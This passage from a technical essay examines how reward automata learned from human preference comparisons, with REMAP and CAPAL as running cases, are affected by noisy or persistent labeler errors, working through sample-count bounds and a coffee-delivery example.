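In the example above, a vote may fail with probability 0.05/657, or odds of about 13,000 to 1 against failure. A lead of seven gives odds of 4^7 = 16,384 to 1, so the learner stops there. Because 80% of answers raise the lead and 20% lower it, it grows by 0.6 per asking on average and reaches seven after about 12 askings. With η = 0.4, each additional vote of lead multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so the required lead is 24, which takes about 120 askings on average. Both averages are roughly a third of the number of askings the exact fixed vote needs.

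The rule requires a value for the error rate η. Setting it too high is safe but makes the learner wait for a larger lead than necessary, while setting it too low makes the learner stop too soon. The rule also fails if the two items are equal and the labeler has to choose one. Each answer is then equally likely to move the lead in either direction, and the learner stops when the lead reaches seven on one side. This takes asking the question 49 times on average (the square of the lead), and the learner then reports a difference that does not exist.

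### Spreading effort across a sort

A learner can also ask fewer questions by accepting some doubt about individual comparisons and relying on later ones to expose mistakes. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) worked out how much this saves for several standard problems, assuming that errors are independent and that each answer is right with probability at least p, a constant above 1/2.

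They start with the vote on every comparison, which turns any procedure that makes at most d comparisons without noise into one that makes on the order of d log(d/δ) with noise. They then ask when the extra logarithm can be avoided, and finding the best of N items is one such case. One of their algorithms resembles a basketball championship in which each pair of teams plays one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. Most of the games are in the early rounds, but the best team plays only one opponent per round, so mistakes between weaker teams do no harm. The total number of games stays proportional to N, and the chance that the best team is eliminated stays below a constant times 1 − p. Multiplying the number of games in every round by a factor on the order of log(1/δ) reduces that chance to δ.

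Sorting N items by taking a vote on every comparison would require on the order of N log N · log(N/δ) questions. Feige and colleagues prove that on the order of N log(N/δ) is enough, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their method inserts items one at a time into a sorted list, finding each item's place with a search that can backtrack. If an early wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the list, later answers keep pointing toward the edge of that half and the search goes back, so no single answer has to be almost certainly correct.

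The later paper on noisy sorting determined the constant. At an error rate of 10%, the best possible algorithm sorts N items with about 2.28 · N log₂ N noisy comparisons as N grows. The best earlier algorithm took 6.21 · N log₂ N. At an error rate of 20%, the formula gives a constant of about 4.43, or roughly 19,900 comparisons for 500 items, although the result is exact only in the limit of long lists.

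This is more than the 7,700 answers that early stopping seemed to need for the same 500 sequences, because noisy sorting solves a harder problem. Sorting 500 distinct items takes at least 3,768 comparisons in the worst case, even with a perfect labeler. REMAP's 657 comparisons are enough because most sequences in a reward automaton's table have the same few outputs, and REMAP saves questions by learning that sequences are equal. The early-stopping rule can't report equality, so the 7,700 figure would hold only with some additional way to recognize ties.

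None of the sorting theorems guarantees that the groups of equal items will be identified. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, the labeler can say only that the first item is larger or that the second is. *Rounds vs. Queries Tradeoff in Noisy Computation* (Goyal and Saks, 2010) assumes for simplicity that all the values are distinct. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* allows equal items but treats the one that comes earlier in the input list as smaller. The resulting sorted list is correct, but it doesn't show where one group of equal items ends and the next begins.

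A correct order makes ties easier to find. If there are two outputs, the ordered list has at most one boundary between them, and the learner can locate it by testing whether the first sequence equals the last, then whether it equals the middle one, and so on. For 500 sequences this takes about ten tests. But testing whether two sequences are equal is different from voting on which is better, and it can take far more repeated questions.

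### When the right answer is "equally good"

Ties are normal for REMAP. In the coffee run, 35 of the 45 sequences have output 0 and ten have output 1. REMAP needs at least 34 "equally good" answers to unite the first group and at least nine to unite the second.

How a labeler behaves near a tie depends on the model of choice. The standard one in preference learning is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the labeler always picks one of the two sequences, and that the probability of picking A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

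P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

If two sequences have equal rewards, the labeler picks each half of the time. If sequence A's reward is one unit higher, the labeler picks A 73% of the time, and if it is much higher, the labeler almost always picks A. The unit is a convention, since a more accurate labeler behaves as though all the rewards were multiplied by a constant greater than one.

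Under this model a single η no longer describes the labeler, since the error rate is 27% for a gap of 1 and approaches 50% as the gap shrinks. In a true tie neither answer is wrong, so the majority answer is meaningless no matter how many times the question is repeated. To detect a tie, the learner has to determine whether the share of answers favoring A is closer to 1/2 or to the value that the smallest possible gap would give. REMAP can determine that gap because it receives the list of permitted outputs in advance.

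For a small gap g, the Bradley-Terry curve is nearly straight and moves the share from 1/2 to about 1/2 + g/4. The random fluctuation in the share after r askings is about 1/(2√r). To see the shift, the learner must make the fluctuation several times smaller than g/4, so √r has to grow like 1/g and r like 1/g². A threshold halfway between the two shares, with the same exponential bound as before, gives

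r ≈ 32 · ln(2M/δ) / g².

The table shows the askings per comparison, calculated with the exact curve for 657 comparisons and δ = 0.05.

| Reward gap | Share picking the better sequence | Askings to find which is better | Askings to distinguish the gap from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 89 | 382 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 317 | 1,358 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 7,600 | 32,620 |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | about 759,000 | about 3.3 million |

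Recognizing a tie takes about four times as many answers as finding the better sequence, because the threshold is only half as far from each share. With outputs of 0 and 1, the run of 657 comparisons takes about 251,000 answers. Adding an output of 0.9 for cold coffee reduces the smallest gap between outputs to 0.1 and raises the total to about 21 million answers.

These figures again come from a somewhat loose bound, but no better analysis will change their order of magnitude by much. Each answer is like a flip of a coin that is either fair or lands heads 52.5% of the time, and a single flip gives very little information about which. A standard argument from information theory shows that any test using a fixed number of answers needs at least 6,500 to tell the two apart with the reliability required here.

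The learner doesn't have to ask the full number of questions about every pair. It can keep an interval around the observed share, wide enough to remain valid however often the learner checks it, and stop asking once the interval excludes either a tie or every permitted gap. With the cold-coffee output included, a pair that differs by a full unit would typically take about 200 questions, while a true tie would take about 25,000. REMAP's tables consist mostly of ties, so the total reduction in questions is smaller than the figure of 200 suggests.

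### Estimating rewards instead of sorting

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, study how many comparisons it takes to recover the reward function behind a person's choices. Their reward at each step depends only on the current situation and action, so the results don't cover rewards that depend on history, as a reward automaton's do, but they help explain what determines the number of comparisons needed.

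The first case is a labeler who always picks the better of two unequal sequences. Let K be the number of combinations of situation and action. A learner that must choose all its questions in advance may need K(K − 1)/2 of them for each step of the task, one for every pair of combinations. A learner that can choose each question after seeing the last answer still needs on the order of K log₂ K, by the same reasoning that limits sorting. For K = 20, the first count is 190 and K log₂ K is about 86. If the learner skips even one comparison between neighbors in the true order, the recovered reward can be wrong by almost the whole permitted range.

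In the definition that Drago and colleagues use, even this "deterministic" labeler gives each answer with probability 1/2 when two sequences have equal rewards. A learner that asks only once cannot tell such a tie from a real preference. Repeating the question exposes the tie quickly. The labeler always gives the same answer for unequal sequences, so two different answers prove that the rewards are equal.

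With a Bradley-Terry labeler, the learner estimates the share for each pair and converts it back into a difference in reward. Near-ties are the best questions to ask because the curve relating reward difference to share is steepest at a share of 1/2, where a given error in the share causes the smallest error in the reward difference. By the authors' bound, a pair on which the labeler picks one sequence 90% of the time must be asked about nearly eight times as often as a near-tie for the same accuracy. The authors find this counterintuitive and suggest it may be a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model for this purpose.

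This result is consistent with the table above, where near-ties require very many repeated questions, because the two concern different goals. An estimate that is off by 0.05 may be good enough as an estimate. But REMAP has to decide whether two unknowns are the same, and an error of 0.05 is too large to settle that if the true gap might be 0.1. In both cases the number of repeats grows as one over the square of the allowed error. For REMAP, that error must be less than half the smallest gap.

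Drago and colleagues consider only rewards without memory because, if the reward could depend on the history in any way, every possible sequence would have to appear in at least one question, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. A reward automaton avoids this problem because a few states determine the outputs of all sequences, so REMAP's count of comparisons stays polynomial. But their theorems give no figure for a noisy labeler and an automaton, and nobody appears to have proven one that includes the extra questions needed to handle ties under Bradley-Terry.

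### What a third answer changes

REMAP's labeler may answer "equally good", which can eliminate most of the repeated questions. If the labeler gives that answer for 80% of true ties and recognizes real differences equally often, a tie can be treated as an ordinary comparison with η = 0.2. The learner then needs to ask the question 53 times according to the formula, or 33 times according to the exact calculation, regardless of the size of the reward gap.

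The second condition is the doubtful one, because a person who calls true ties equal will probably also call very small differences equal. In *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons*, Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues (2015) model this limit on telling items apart as a threshold below which the outcome of a comparison is unpredictable. If the labeler can also answer "equally good", that is the natural answer below the threshold.

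Suppose a hot delivery is worth 1 and a cold one 0.9, and the labeler says the hot one is "equally good" 60% of the time, "better" 21% and "worse" 19%. The most frequent answer is now wrong, so the error is persistent. Without the "equally good" option, the same labeler would have picked the hot delivery 52.5% of the time, and a learner that repeated the question enough times would have found the difference. "Better" still outnumbers "worse" in the same proportion, so a learner can still find the difference by counting only those two answers. But it then discards 60% of the answers, which raises the number of times it must ask from about 32,600 to about 81,500.

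The right answer can be the most common one without reaching half, for example with 40% against 35% for "equally good". The number of askings needed then depends on its lead, which here is five percentage points. For a lead of g over one rival, the error bound after r askings is exp(−r · g²/2). At the reliability used throughout this example, a single comparison needs about 7,600 askings.

Allowing "equally good" as a third answer is therefore useful when the permitted outputs are far apart, as 0 and 1 are for most people. When some outputs are close, the learner should record how often each answer was given, because a most frequent answer of "equally good" could mean either a tie or a difference too small to notice.

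### When the labeler remembers

All these budgets assume that each answer is drawn independently. Goyal and Saks call it unrealistic to suppose that every answer is independently wrong with exactly the same probability. They describe a weaker condition, in which each answer is wrong with probability at most η, regardless of which other answers are wrong. This is equivalent to drawing the errors independently and then letting an adversary cancel some of them. Canceling errors can't turn a correct majority into a wrong one, so the majority-vote bound still holds if the labeler is sometimes more accurate than expected.

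Memory can violate even the weaker condition, because people who have just called *cd* better than *cx* are likely to say so again. After one wrong answer, another is then more probable than η. The effect on the vote depends on which earlier answer they copy. Suppose that on each repetition the labeler copies the previous answer with probability 1/2 and otherwise judges afresh with η = 0.2. The answers come in streaks, so the vote needs roughly three times as many repetitions for the same reliability. It still converges to the truth because every fresh judgment can start a new streak.

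If the labeler copies the first answer instead, the vote may never converge to the correct answer. After a wrong first answer, each later answer is wrong with probability c + 0.2(1 − c), where c is the probability of copying. This exceeds 1/2 when c is above 0.375. The majority then settles on the labeler's first answer, and more repetitions cannot bring the vote's error rate below the original 20%. In a run of 657 comparisons, about 131 would still be wrong after 35,000 answers, and the learner could not detect this from the votes because they would be nearly unanimous.

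## What does one uncorrected error do to the automaton?

A labeler who answers 99% of comparisons correctly will almost certainly make at least one mistake in a run of 657. The chance of making none is 0.99^657, or about 0.14%, and the expected number of mistakes is between six and seven. Even at an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one mistake is 48%. The effect of a wrong answer depends on what the answer was and when in the sort it came, and the coffee task is small enough to trace both effects.

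### A false "equally good"

After the first counterexample, REMAP has to sort *cd*, *cc*, *cx*, *cdc*, *cdd* and *cdx*. If quicksort compares the others with *cd*, the labeler might correctly say that *cdc* and *cdd* are as good as *cd* and that *cx* and *cdx* are worse, but wrongly say that *cc* is as good as *cd*. Quicksort then sorts only the sequences judged better or worse than *cd*, so it never returns to *cc*. Unification then gives *cc* the same unknown, *v*, as the deliveries.

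Suppose no later question involves *cc*, and the rest of the run goes as before. In the columns for ε, *d* and *cd*, the row of *cc* should read *u*, *v*, *v*, like the row of *c*. It instead reads *v*, *v*, *v*, like the row of *cd*. The learner ends up with the right number of states, four, but one wrong transition, which leads from "coffee" to "delivered" when the agent fetches coffee a second time. An agent trained on this automaton has no reason to walk to the desk if fetching coffee twice is quicker.

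The automaton is wrong only about sequences such as *cc*, *ccc* and *dcc*, in which the robot fetches coffee at least twice without delivering it or hitting an obstacle. The sampler used in REMAP's tests would draw such a sequence about 3.3% of the time, so a check with 25 samples would pass the automaton about 43% of the time. (Both figures are calculated from the running example.)

With an exact equivalence query, the labeler has to return a counterexample. If it is *cc*, with output 0, then *v* must be 0, but the first counterexample required *v* to be 1, so the constraint solver finds no solution. If it is *ccc* or *dcc*, the learner adds states to reconcile the new output with the old mistake. The smallest automaton that is correct on every sequence except *cc* has seven states, because it needs three extra states to recognize when the sequence so far is exactly ε, *c* or *cc*. Once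 the learner builds it, *cc* is the only counterexample left, and it leads to the same contradiction.

So far the false answer has moved only one sequence. A false answer does more damage when both sequences already belong to groups, because unification merges whole groups. In the next step of the same run, the learner adds the column *d* and merges seven new sequences into its sorted list of ten. Suppose all earlier answers were right, and the labeler now says that *xd* is as good as *cd*. The learner has already found that *xd* is equal to the other new failures and that these are equal to ε, so the answer merges both reward levels, and all 17 sequences share one unknown, *u*. The table is then trivially closed and consistent. But unification has also rewritten earlier answers such as "*cd* is better than *cx*" as *u* < *u*. No value satisfies this, so REMAP stops without proposing an automaton.

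The learner doesn't notice that it has merged two reward levels if it has no answer that ranks one above the other. Suppose the designer has added the output of 0.9 for cold coffee, and the learner already has a group of hot deliveries when it meets its first cold ones. If a single comparison decides how the two groups relate, and the labeler calls them equal, the learner assigns every cold delivery the same unknown as the hot ones. It detects the mistake only if a later counterexample happens to be a cold delivery.

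### A false "better"

The opposite mistake separates sequences that belong together. The learner starts by comparing *c*, *d* and *x* with ε, and all four have output 0. A labeler might easily say that *c* is better than ε, because a robot holding coffee has made progress.

The row of *c* now differs from the row of ε, so the table is no longer closed. The learner moves *c* to the upper part and queries *cc*, *cd* and *cx*. If it places each one by comparing it with one member of each level, *cc* and *cx* go on the same level as ε, and *cd* goes on a third level, above *c*. The row of *cd* is also new, so the learner moves *cd* to the upper part and queries *cdc*, *cdd* and *cdx*. Before its first hypothesis, the learner has sorted ten sequences and found three states, compared with four sequences and one state in the error-free run.

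If the designer has permitted only two outputs, the solver cannot assign three levels and stops the run. If the designer has also permitted 0.9, the solver assigns 0, 0.9 and 1. The resulting automaton gives 0.9 for picking up coffee. The automaton also returns the robot to "no coffee" when the robot picks up a second cup, because the labeler judged *cc* correctly and *c* incorrectly.

A longer list of permitted outputs therefore makes a false "better" harder to detect. The coffee task, with two outputs, is a favorable case.

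### Why an efficient sort hides errors

500 sequences form 124,750 pairs. REMAP queries 657 of them, roughly one in 190, and infers the rest by transitivity. Linking 500 sequences takes at least 499 comparisons, so at most 158 are surplus, and only surplus answers can contradict other answers.

The same inferences can spread a mistake even when later answers are correct. Once the learner has wrongly classed *cc* as a delivery, it may ask the labeler to compare *cc* with a new failure such as *dd*. The labeler correctly says the two are equally good, so the learner classes *dd* as a delivery too.

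The appendix of *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* also describes a slower way to fill the table, which compares every new sequence with every other and takes 990 comparisons for the coffee task. A false answer about *cc* would then contradict dozens of others. But at an error rate of 1%, the chance that all 990 answers are right is about 0.005%, so nearly every run would end in a contradiction, and REMAP has no rule for choosing which answer to drop. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri promise a solution to the constraints only "as long as the teacher provides consistent preferences."

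Every hypothesis REMAP proposes provably satisfies all recorded constraints. The correct automaton violates the constraint from a false answer, so REMAP can never propose it once that answer is recorded. The run therefore cannot succeed with exact equivalence queries, which accept only the correct automaton. If equivalence is instead checked on a sample, the run can end with an automaton that is wrong on cases the sample missed.

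### Conflicting answers in a fixed set

A learner that works from comparisons collected in advance may have many redundant answers, but it still needs a rule for using them. Hazhar Rahmani and Jie Fu's *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* has no such rule. Their method puts two sequences in the same group if a chain of "equally good" answers connects them, and treats each group as one rank. It then builds a tree with a separate state for every beginning of a sequence, and merges states unless that would force states of different ranks together.

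One false "equally good" can overrule any number of correct answers in this procedure. Suppose the fixed set contains all 990 pairs from the coffee task, and the only mistake is that *cc* is as good as *cd*. The set also contains 349 correct strict answers between the 35 failures and the ten deliveries. The false answer nevertheless connects the two groups, so all 45 sequences have the same rank. Each strict answer now relates that rank to itself. The method's definition of the ranking already counts every rank as at least as good as itself, so these answers add nothing and disappear. State merging then reduces the tree to a single state. REMAP would at least have stopped at *u* < *u*. (This outcome follows from the published definitions; Rahmani and Fu do not discuss the case.)

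Two strict answers in opposite directions create a cycle in the ranking. The definition of a preference automaton forbids such a cycle, but the merging step checks only whether ranks are the same, so it does not stop.

Rahmani and Fu assume that the comparisons come from a true automaton, and their guarantee covers only sets of comparisons that are correct and rich enough. They tested the method on a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. When they compared each sequence with half of the others, the method recovered the right automaton from three of ten random sets of 100 sequences and from all ten random sets of 700. Each set of 700 sequences contains at least 122,500 comparisons. A labeler with a 1% error rate would get more than 1,200 of them wrong, so more data would make a ruinous false tie more likely.

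### Accepting some violated answers

The alternative to satisfying every answer is to put a price on violating one. The learner then looks for the automaton A with the lowest total cost,

cost(A) = λ · (number of states) + w · (number of violated answers),

where λ is the price of a state and w the price of a violation.

The error rate determines w. Suppose the labeler has two possible answers and gives the wrong one with probability η, independently each time. If A is the true automaton and k of the M recorded answers violate it, the probability of that record is

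η^k · (1 − η)^(M − k) = (1 − η)^M · (η/(1 − η))^k.

Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a constant plus k · ln((1 − η)/η). The constant is the same for every automaton, so the price of a violation is

w = ln((1 − η)/η).

The penalty for leaving an answer unsatisfied is 4.60 at an error rate of 1%, 1.39 at 20% and 0.41 at 40%. At 50% it is zero, since the answers contain no information. As the error rate η approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit, and the learner must satisfy every answer, as in REMAP. With three possible answers and errors split evenly between the two wrong ones, the penalty at 20% rises to 2.08, because each particular wrong answer is less likely.

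Suppose the learner has compared each of the other 44 sequences in the coffee table once with ε, and the labeler wrongly said that *cc* is better. The automaton that counts a second coffee as a delivery satisfies all 44 answers with four states. The right automaton also has four states but violates one answer, so it scores worse under the objective whatever the penalties are. A penalty can help only if the false answer makes the automaton larger or conflicts with other answers.

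Now add three correct answers: *ccc*, *dc* and *dcc* are each as good as ε. The table shows the costs with λ = 1.

| Automaton | States | Violated answers | Cost, η = 0.2 | Cost, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 4 | 1 (*cc*) | 5.39 | 8.60 |
| Second coffee counts as delivery | 4 | 2 (*ccc*, *dcc*) | 6.77 | 13.19 |
| Right, with an exception for *cc* | 7 | 0 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

At an error rate of 20%, the penalty for the violation is smaller than the penalty for the three extra states needed to avoid it, so the objective selects the correct automaton. At 1%, a wrong answer is so improbable that the violation has the larger penalty, and the objective selects the automaton with the exception. The two penalties are equal at an error rate of about 4.7%.

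This derivation doesn't justify λ = 1. One way to set the penalty is to count the possible machines. With three events and two outputs, a machine with n states can be wired in n^(3n) · 2^n ways, so there are about 1,700 times as many four-state machines as three-state ones. A learner that considers both sizes equally likely in advance, and all machines of one size equally likely, should therefore apply a penalty of ln 1,700, or about 7.4, for the fourth state.

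The penalty on states can remove a state the task needs. Consider a three-state automaton that rewards the robot for reaching the desk without hitting anything, with or without coffee. It is wrong about only two of the 45 sequences in the coffee task's table, *d* and *dd*. If the labeler answers all 44 comparisons correctly and the assumed error rate is 20%, this automaton incurs a penalty of 2.8 for violated comparisons but avoids a penalty of 7.4 for a fourth state. The learner therefore drops the coffee requirement even though the labeler made no mistake. Gathering more evidence can fix this. If errors are random, it is enough on average to repeat the comparisons of *d* and *dd* with ε five times each, or 46 times each at an error rate of 40%.

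Repeating a comparison is harmful if the errors are persistent, because the formula treats every answer as new evidence. At η = 0.2 and λ = 1, ten copies of the same wrong answer about *cc* would raise the cost of the right automaton to 17.9, while the costs of the other two automata in the table would stay at 6.77 and 7.00. The learner would therefore choose the one that counts a second coffee as a delivery. It should count such an answer only once. Even then, a penalty does not protect against a patterned bias, because an automaton that reproduces the bias violates none of the answers.

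Adding the penalty to REMAP would require changing more than its solver, which only chooses output values after unification has merged the unknowns and the rows have fixed the states. A learner that may later reject an "equally good" answer cannot use that answer to merge unknowns, so it would have to search over whole automata. Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether an automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons, which means that no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. Searching with penalties is no easier, since a large enough penalty on violations turns it back into the original problem.

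### Noise in the rewards and in the events

In Corazza, Gavran and Neider's *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, the noise is in the numerical rewards rather than the comparisons. Their example is a mining task in which an agent finds equipment, digs up gold or platinum and takes it to market, where the price fluctuates. The same sequence of events may earn 0.95 on one day and 1 on another. No ordinary reward machine can output both for that sequence, so a learner that requires exact consistency finds no machine, or an oversized one if the fluctuations fall on different sequences.

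They let each transition output a probability distribution and require only that every observed reward lie within a known distance ε_c of the distribution's mean. The learner uses a constraint solver to find the smallest machine that meets this requirement. When a new observation contradicts the machine, the learner first tries to adjust the means, and infers a new machine if that fails. Getting the means right is enough, since two machines with the same expected rewards lead to the same best behavior. In two case studies, this method did better than learners that ignore the noise and better than the baseline that averages repeated samples.

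The method requires the noise to be small compared with the differences between mean rewards. Corazza, Gavran and Neider assume that if one interval of width 2ε_c can cover two reward distributions, the two have the same mean. This assumption fails if one distribution is uniform between 0.1 and 0.2 and the other is uniform between 0 and 1, because any interval that covers the second also covers the first, but their means are 0.15 and 0.5.

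This remedy doesn't work for comparisons. A reward with bounded noise always places the mean within a known interval, so the learner can widen its intervals and still require the automaton to satisfy every observation. A wrong comparison reverses the true order, so adding a margin can't make it correct.

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) deals with noisy event detection. Each event has a sensor with known probabilities of detecting the event when it happens and staying silent when it doesn't. The learner combines the sensor's reading with the event's prior frequency to estimate how likely it is that the event happened. For example, if the robot hits an obstacle on 10% of steps and the sensor is right 90% of the time whether or not there is a collision, an alarm means a collision only half the time.

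Their method, PROB-IRM, uses the kind of objective derived above. It passes the recorded sequences to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, and ILASP minimizes the length of the rules plus a penalty for each example they fail to explain. The rules must explain any example with an infinite penalty. Parać and colleagues draw versions of each uncertain sequence at random according to their probabilities. They rejected the simpler approach of using only the most likely version because it discards every other possibility. The method learns a new machine whenever the agent produces a sequence that the current one probably doesn't accept.

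The test tasks were office errands in a 12-by-9 grid, such as fetching coffee and mail in either order and taking both to the office. Over a wide range of noise levels, agents using the learned machines performed about as well as agents using machines written by hand, although the learned machines were not always perfect.

The successor paper, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, keeps the sensor model and the penalty but replaces the agent's lookup tables with neural networks, so the method also works when positions vary continuously. The agents again performed as well as those with handwritten machines, and they outperformed agents that used a recurrent neural network to remember past events.

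In the 2024 version, the agent always observes with certainty whether an episode has ended and whether it achieved the goal. Its uncertainty is about which events occurred, whereas a fallible labeler creates uncertainty about how good known events were. A learner with such a labeler could use the same objective, but it would have to estimate the labeler's error rate to set the penalty for a violated comparison, because sensor accuracies would not determine that penalty.

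## Can scattered persistent errors be outvoted by other sequences?

A labeler who persistently takes *dcd* for a failure will do so however often the learner asks. But the learner can ask about *cd*, *ccd*, *ddcd* or any of the infinitely many other sequences that also end in the "delivered" state, since the automaton gives them all the same output. Suppose the labeler misjudges 20% of all sequences, each independently. If the learner asks about nine different sequences that end in the same state, the majority answer is right 98% of the time.

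To pool answers this way, the learner must know which sequences end in the same state, which is what it is trying to find out. It can instead compare two beginnings over many endings. Scattered errors make the rows of two beginnings that lead to the same state differ in a few columns, whereas the rows of beginnings that lead to different states should differ in more. This method requires the errors to be scattered. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) reports experiments in which a version of L* that checks its hypotheses by random sampling coped well with random noise but poorly with structured noise.

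### Correcting a fallible expert

A 1995 proof shows that other sequences can outvote scattered persistent errors when an automaton is learned from membership queries. It assumes an expert who answers every query, with errors that are persistent, independent across sequences, and made at any fixed rate below 1/2. The expert's answers form a huge truth table with randomly corrupted entries. The algorithm uses the structure of the automaton to correct most of the corrupted entries, and it runs in polynomial time.

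The structure helps because an automaton with n states has at most n different rows, no matter how many beginnings the learner adds. In the coffee task, a thousand beginnings would fill a thousand rows, but without errors only four would be distinct. A learner can therefore group corrupted rows that nearly match and take the majority answer in each column of a group as the correct entry.

The guarantee covers accuracy on uniformly random sequences. The learner can choose any accuracy short of 100%, but the remaining errors can include the sequences that earn a reward. Of the 59,049 sequences of ten events in the coffee task, only 1,013 have output 1, because most random sequences hit an obstacle. An automaton that never gives a reward is therefore correct on about 98.3% of these sequences, and on about 99.97% of the sequences of 20 events. The learner has to require an accuracy well above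 these figures for the guarantee to ensure that the automaton has learned anything about which sequences earn the reward.

Ron and Rubinfeld, who proved this result, later studied learners that must recover the automaton exactly. In *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (1997), the learner walks through an unknown automaton and can neither return to the start nor receive counterexamples. Exact learning can then take exponential time if some state is hard to reach. For example, if only one series of 20 events leads to a state, as with a combination lock, the learner may have to try billions of series to find it.

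### Why persistence can be harmless

Jackson and colleagues approach persistent noise through averages. Suppose a learner wants to know what share q of some large set of sequences satisfies the task. The labeler says yes to a true success with probability 1 − η and to a true failure with probability η, so the expected share of yes answers is

q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η = η + q(1 − 2η).

The learner can solve this for q by subtracting η from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.2, an observed share of 38% means the true share is about 30%. The division magnifies random fluctuations, so the learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many answers, which is 2.8 times as many at η = 0.2 and 25 times as many at η = 0.4. If the learner doesn't know η, it can run the whole algorithm with several closely spaced values of η and keep the result that disagrees least with the answers.

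The calculation requires the errors within the sample to be independent, and persistent errors violate this only when the same sequence occurs twice. Repeats are rare if the learner draws from a large enough set. Among 10,000 random sequences of 20 events from the coffee task, the chance that any two are identical is about 1.4%. An algorithm that works with averages and tolerates fresh errors will therefore usually tolerate persistent ones too. Jackson and colleagues proved this for two algorithms that learn parity functions and logical formulas, but not for automata.

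Their paper also corrects Jackson's earlier claim that one of these algorithms tolerates persistent noise without modification. The algorithm learns in stages and weights the examples for each stage using their labels and the results of earlier stages. Jackson had overlooked that wrong labels produce wrong weights, so later stages learn from a distorted sample. The corrected version keeps the weights inside averages that it can adjust for noise. The adjustment doesn't reveal which individual labels are wrong, so the method doesn't work for a learner that bases intermediate decisions on single labels.

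### The same-state test

To decide whether two beginnings, u and v, lead to the same state, the learner needs to know the share of endings on which their answers disagree. Suppose the labeler misjudges each sequence independently with probability η.

If u and v lead to the same state, then u and v followed by any ending have the same true output. The two answers disagree only if the labeler misjudged exactly one of the two sequences, which has probability

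2η(1 − η).

This is the noise floor. At η = 0.1, two rows for the same state will typically differ in about 18% of their columns.

If u and v lead to different states, some endings separate them. On a separating ending, the true outputs differ, and the answers disagree if the labeler judged both sequences correctly or both incorrectly. That has probability 1 − 2η(1 − η). If a fraction g of the endings separates the two states, the expected disagreement is

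(1 − g) · 2η(1 − η) + g · (1 − 2η(1 − η)) = 2η(1 − η) + g(1 − 2η)²,

because 1 − 4η(1 − η) equals (1 − 2η)². Different states therefore raise the disagreement above the noise floor by g(1 − 2η)².

The learner puts its threshold halfway up this gap. Hoeffding's inequality, which also gives the majority-vote bound, limits the chance that the observed disagreement over m endings strays from its expected value by half the gap or more. To keep that chance at or below α, the learner needs

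m = 2 ln(2/α) / (g²(1 − 2η)⁴)

endings. The table gives the result for α = 1%.

| Error rate η | g = 0.5 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 104 | about 2,590 | about 65,000 |
| 0.2 | 328 | about 8,180 | about 204,000 |
| 0.4 | about 26,500 | about 662,000 | about 16.6 million |

The error rate matters more here than in a majority vote because each observation depends on two fallible answers. Raising η from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the number of repeats needed in a vote by nine, but the number of endings needed here by 81. The fraction g matters even more in practice. States that differ only after rare events have a tiny g, so the learner is likely to merge them.

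The coffee automaton has such states. Of the 243 possible endings of five events, "no coffee" and "failed" differ on 26, "no coffee" and "coffee" on five, and "coffee" and "delivered" on one. That one is *ccccc*, because any *d* completes the delivery from either state and any *x* ruins both. At η = 0.1, distinguishing "no coffee" from "failed" with random endings of this length would take about 2,260 of them, and only 243 exist. There are more endings at longer lengths, but a smaller share of them avoid the obstacles. The shortest length with enough different endings is 12, where the test would need about 438,000 of them. For the other two pairs, no length has enough endings.

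So the learner can't rely on random endings. If it uses only endings made of *c*, each one separates "coffee" from "delivered", so g is 1 and 26 endings are enough at η = 0.1. But the learner needs a reason to test for that difference before it can choose these endings, and the longest has the robot fetching coffee 25 times. It can keep the endings short by also varying the beginnings, since *c*, *dc*, *cc* and *ddc* all lead to the coffee state.

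The derivation also assumes that the answers for different endings are independent, which fails if one sequence, such as *cd*, fills several cells in a test. If the beginnings u and v differ, using distinct endings that all have the same length ensures that no sequence appears twice in the same test.

### How CAPAL uses the test

Chen and colleagues built CAPAL by replacing the exact comparison of rows in L* with the same-state test.

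CAPAL first estimates η, which sets the noise floor, from a small batch of membership queries, reusing stored answers where it can. It then uses the same-state test to group the beginnings in its table. Each test uses every ending that CAPAL has found useful for separating states, plus a limited number of others to add statistical power. A test stops early once the disagreements exceed the permitted number.

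CAPAL stores a verdict of "different" and reuses it until the endings or the threshold change. It never stores a verdict of "same", so it can undo a mistaken merger in a later round, whereas REMAP's mergers are permanent.

The table is closed if every beginning, extended by one event, passes the test with some beginning already in the upper part. If an extended beginning fails, CAPAL adds it and its prefixes. To make the table consistent, CAPAL keeps a discrimination tree, in which each branching point holds an ending and each leaf holds a group of beginnings. The ending at the point where the paths to two groups split separates those groups. If the same event takes members of one group into two groups, CAPAL puts that event in front of the separating ending and adds the result as a single new column.

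Sometimes a wrong answer keeps that column from separating the members, and CAPAL then tries short endings in turn until it finds one that does. This step acts on individual labels. At η = 0.1, the answers for even two equivalent beginnings differ on 18% of endings, so such a search would find a false separator after five or six tries on average.

Each group becomes a state of the hypothesis. If an earlier counterexample ends in that state, CAPAL uses the counterexample's correct label as the state's output. Otherwise it takes a majority vote across sequences, using the answers for the beginnings in the group.

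When an equivalence query returns a counterexample, CAPAL follows the sequence through the hypothesis and looks for the first transition that disagrees with its grouping of beginnings. If it finds one, it adds the rest of the sequence as a new ending. If it finds none, the transitions are probably right and only an output is wrong, so CAPAL records the correct label and asks no further questions. It adds more endings only if the same counterexample comes back.

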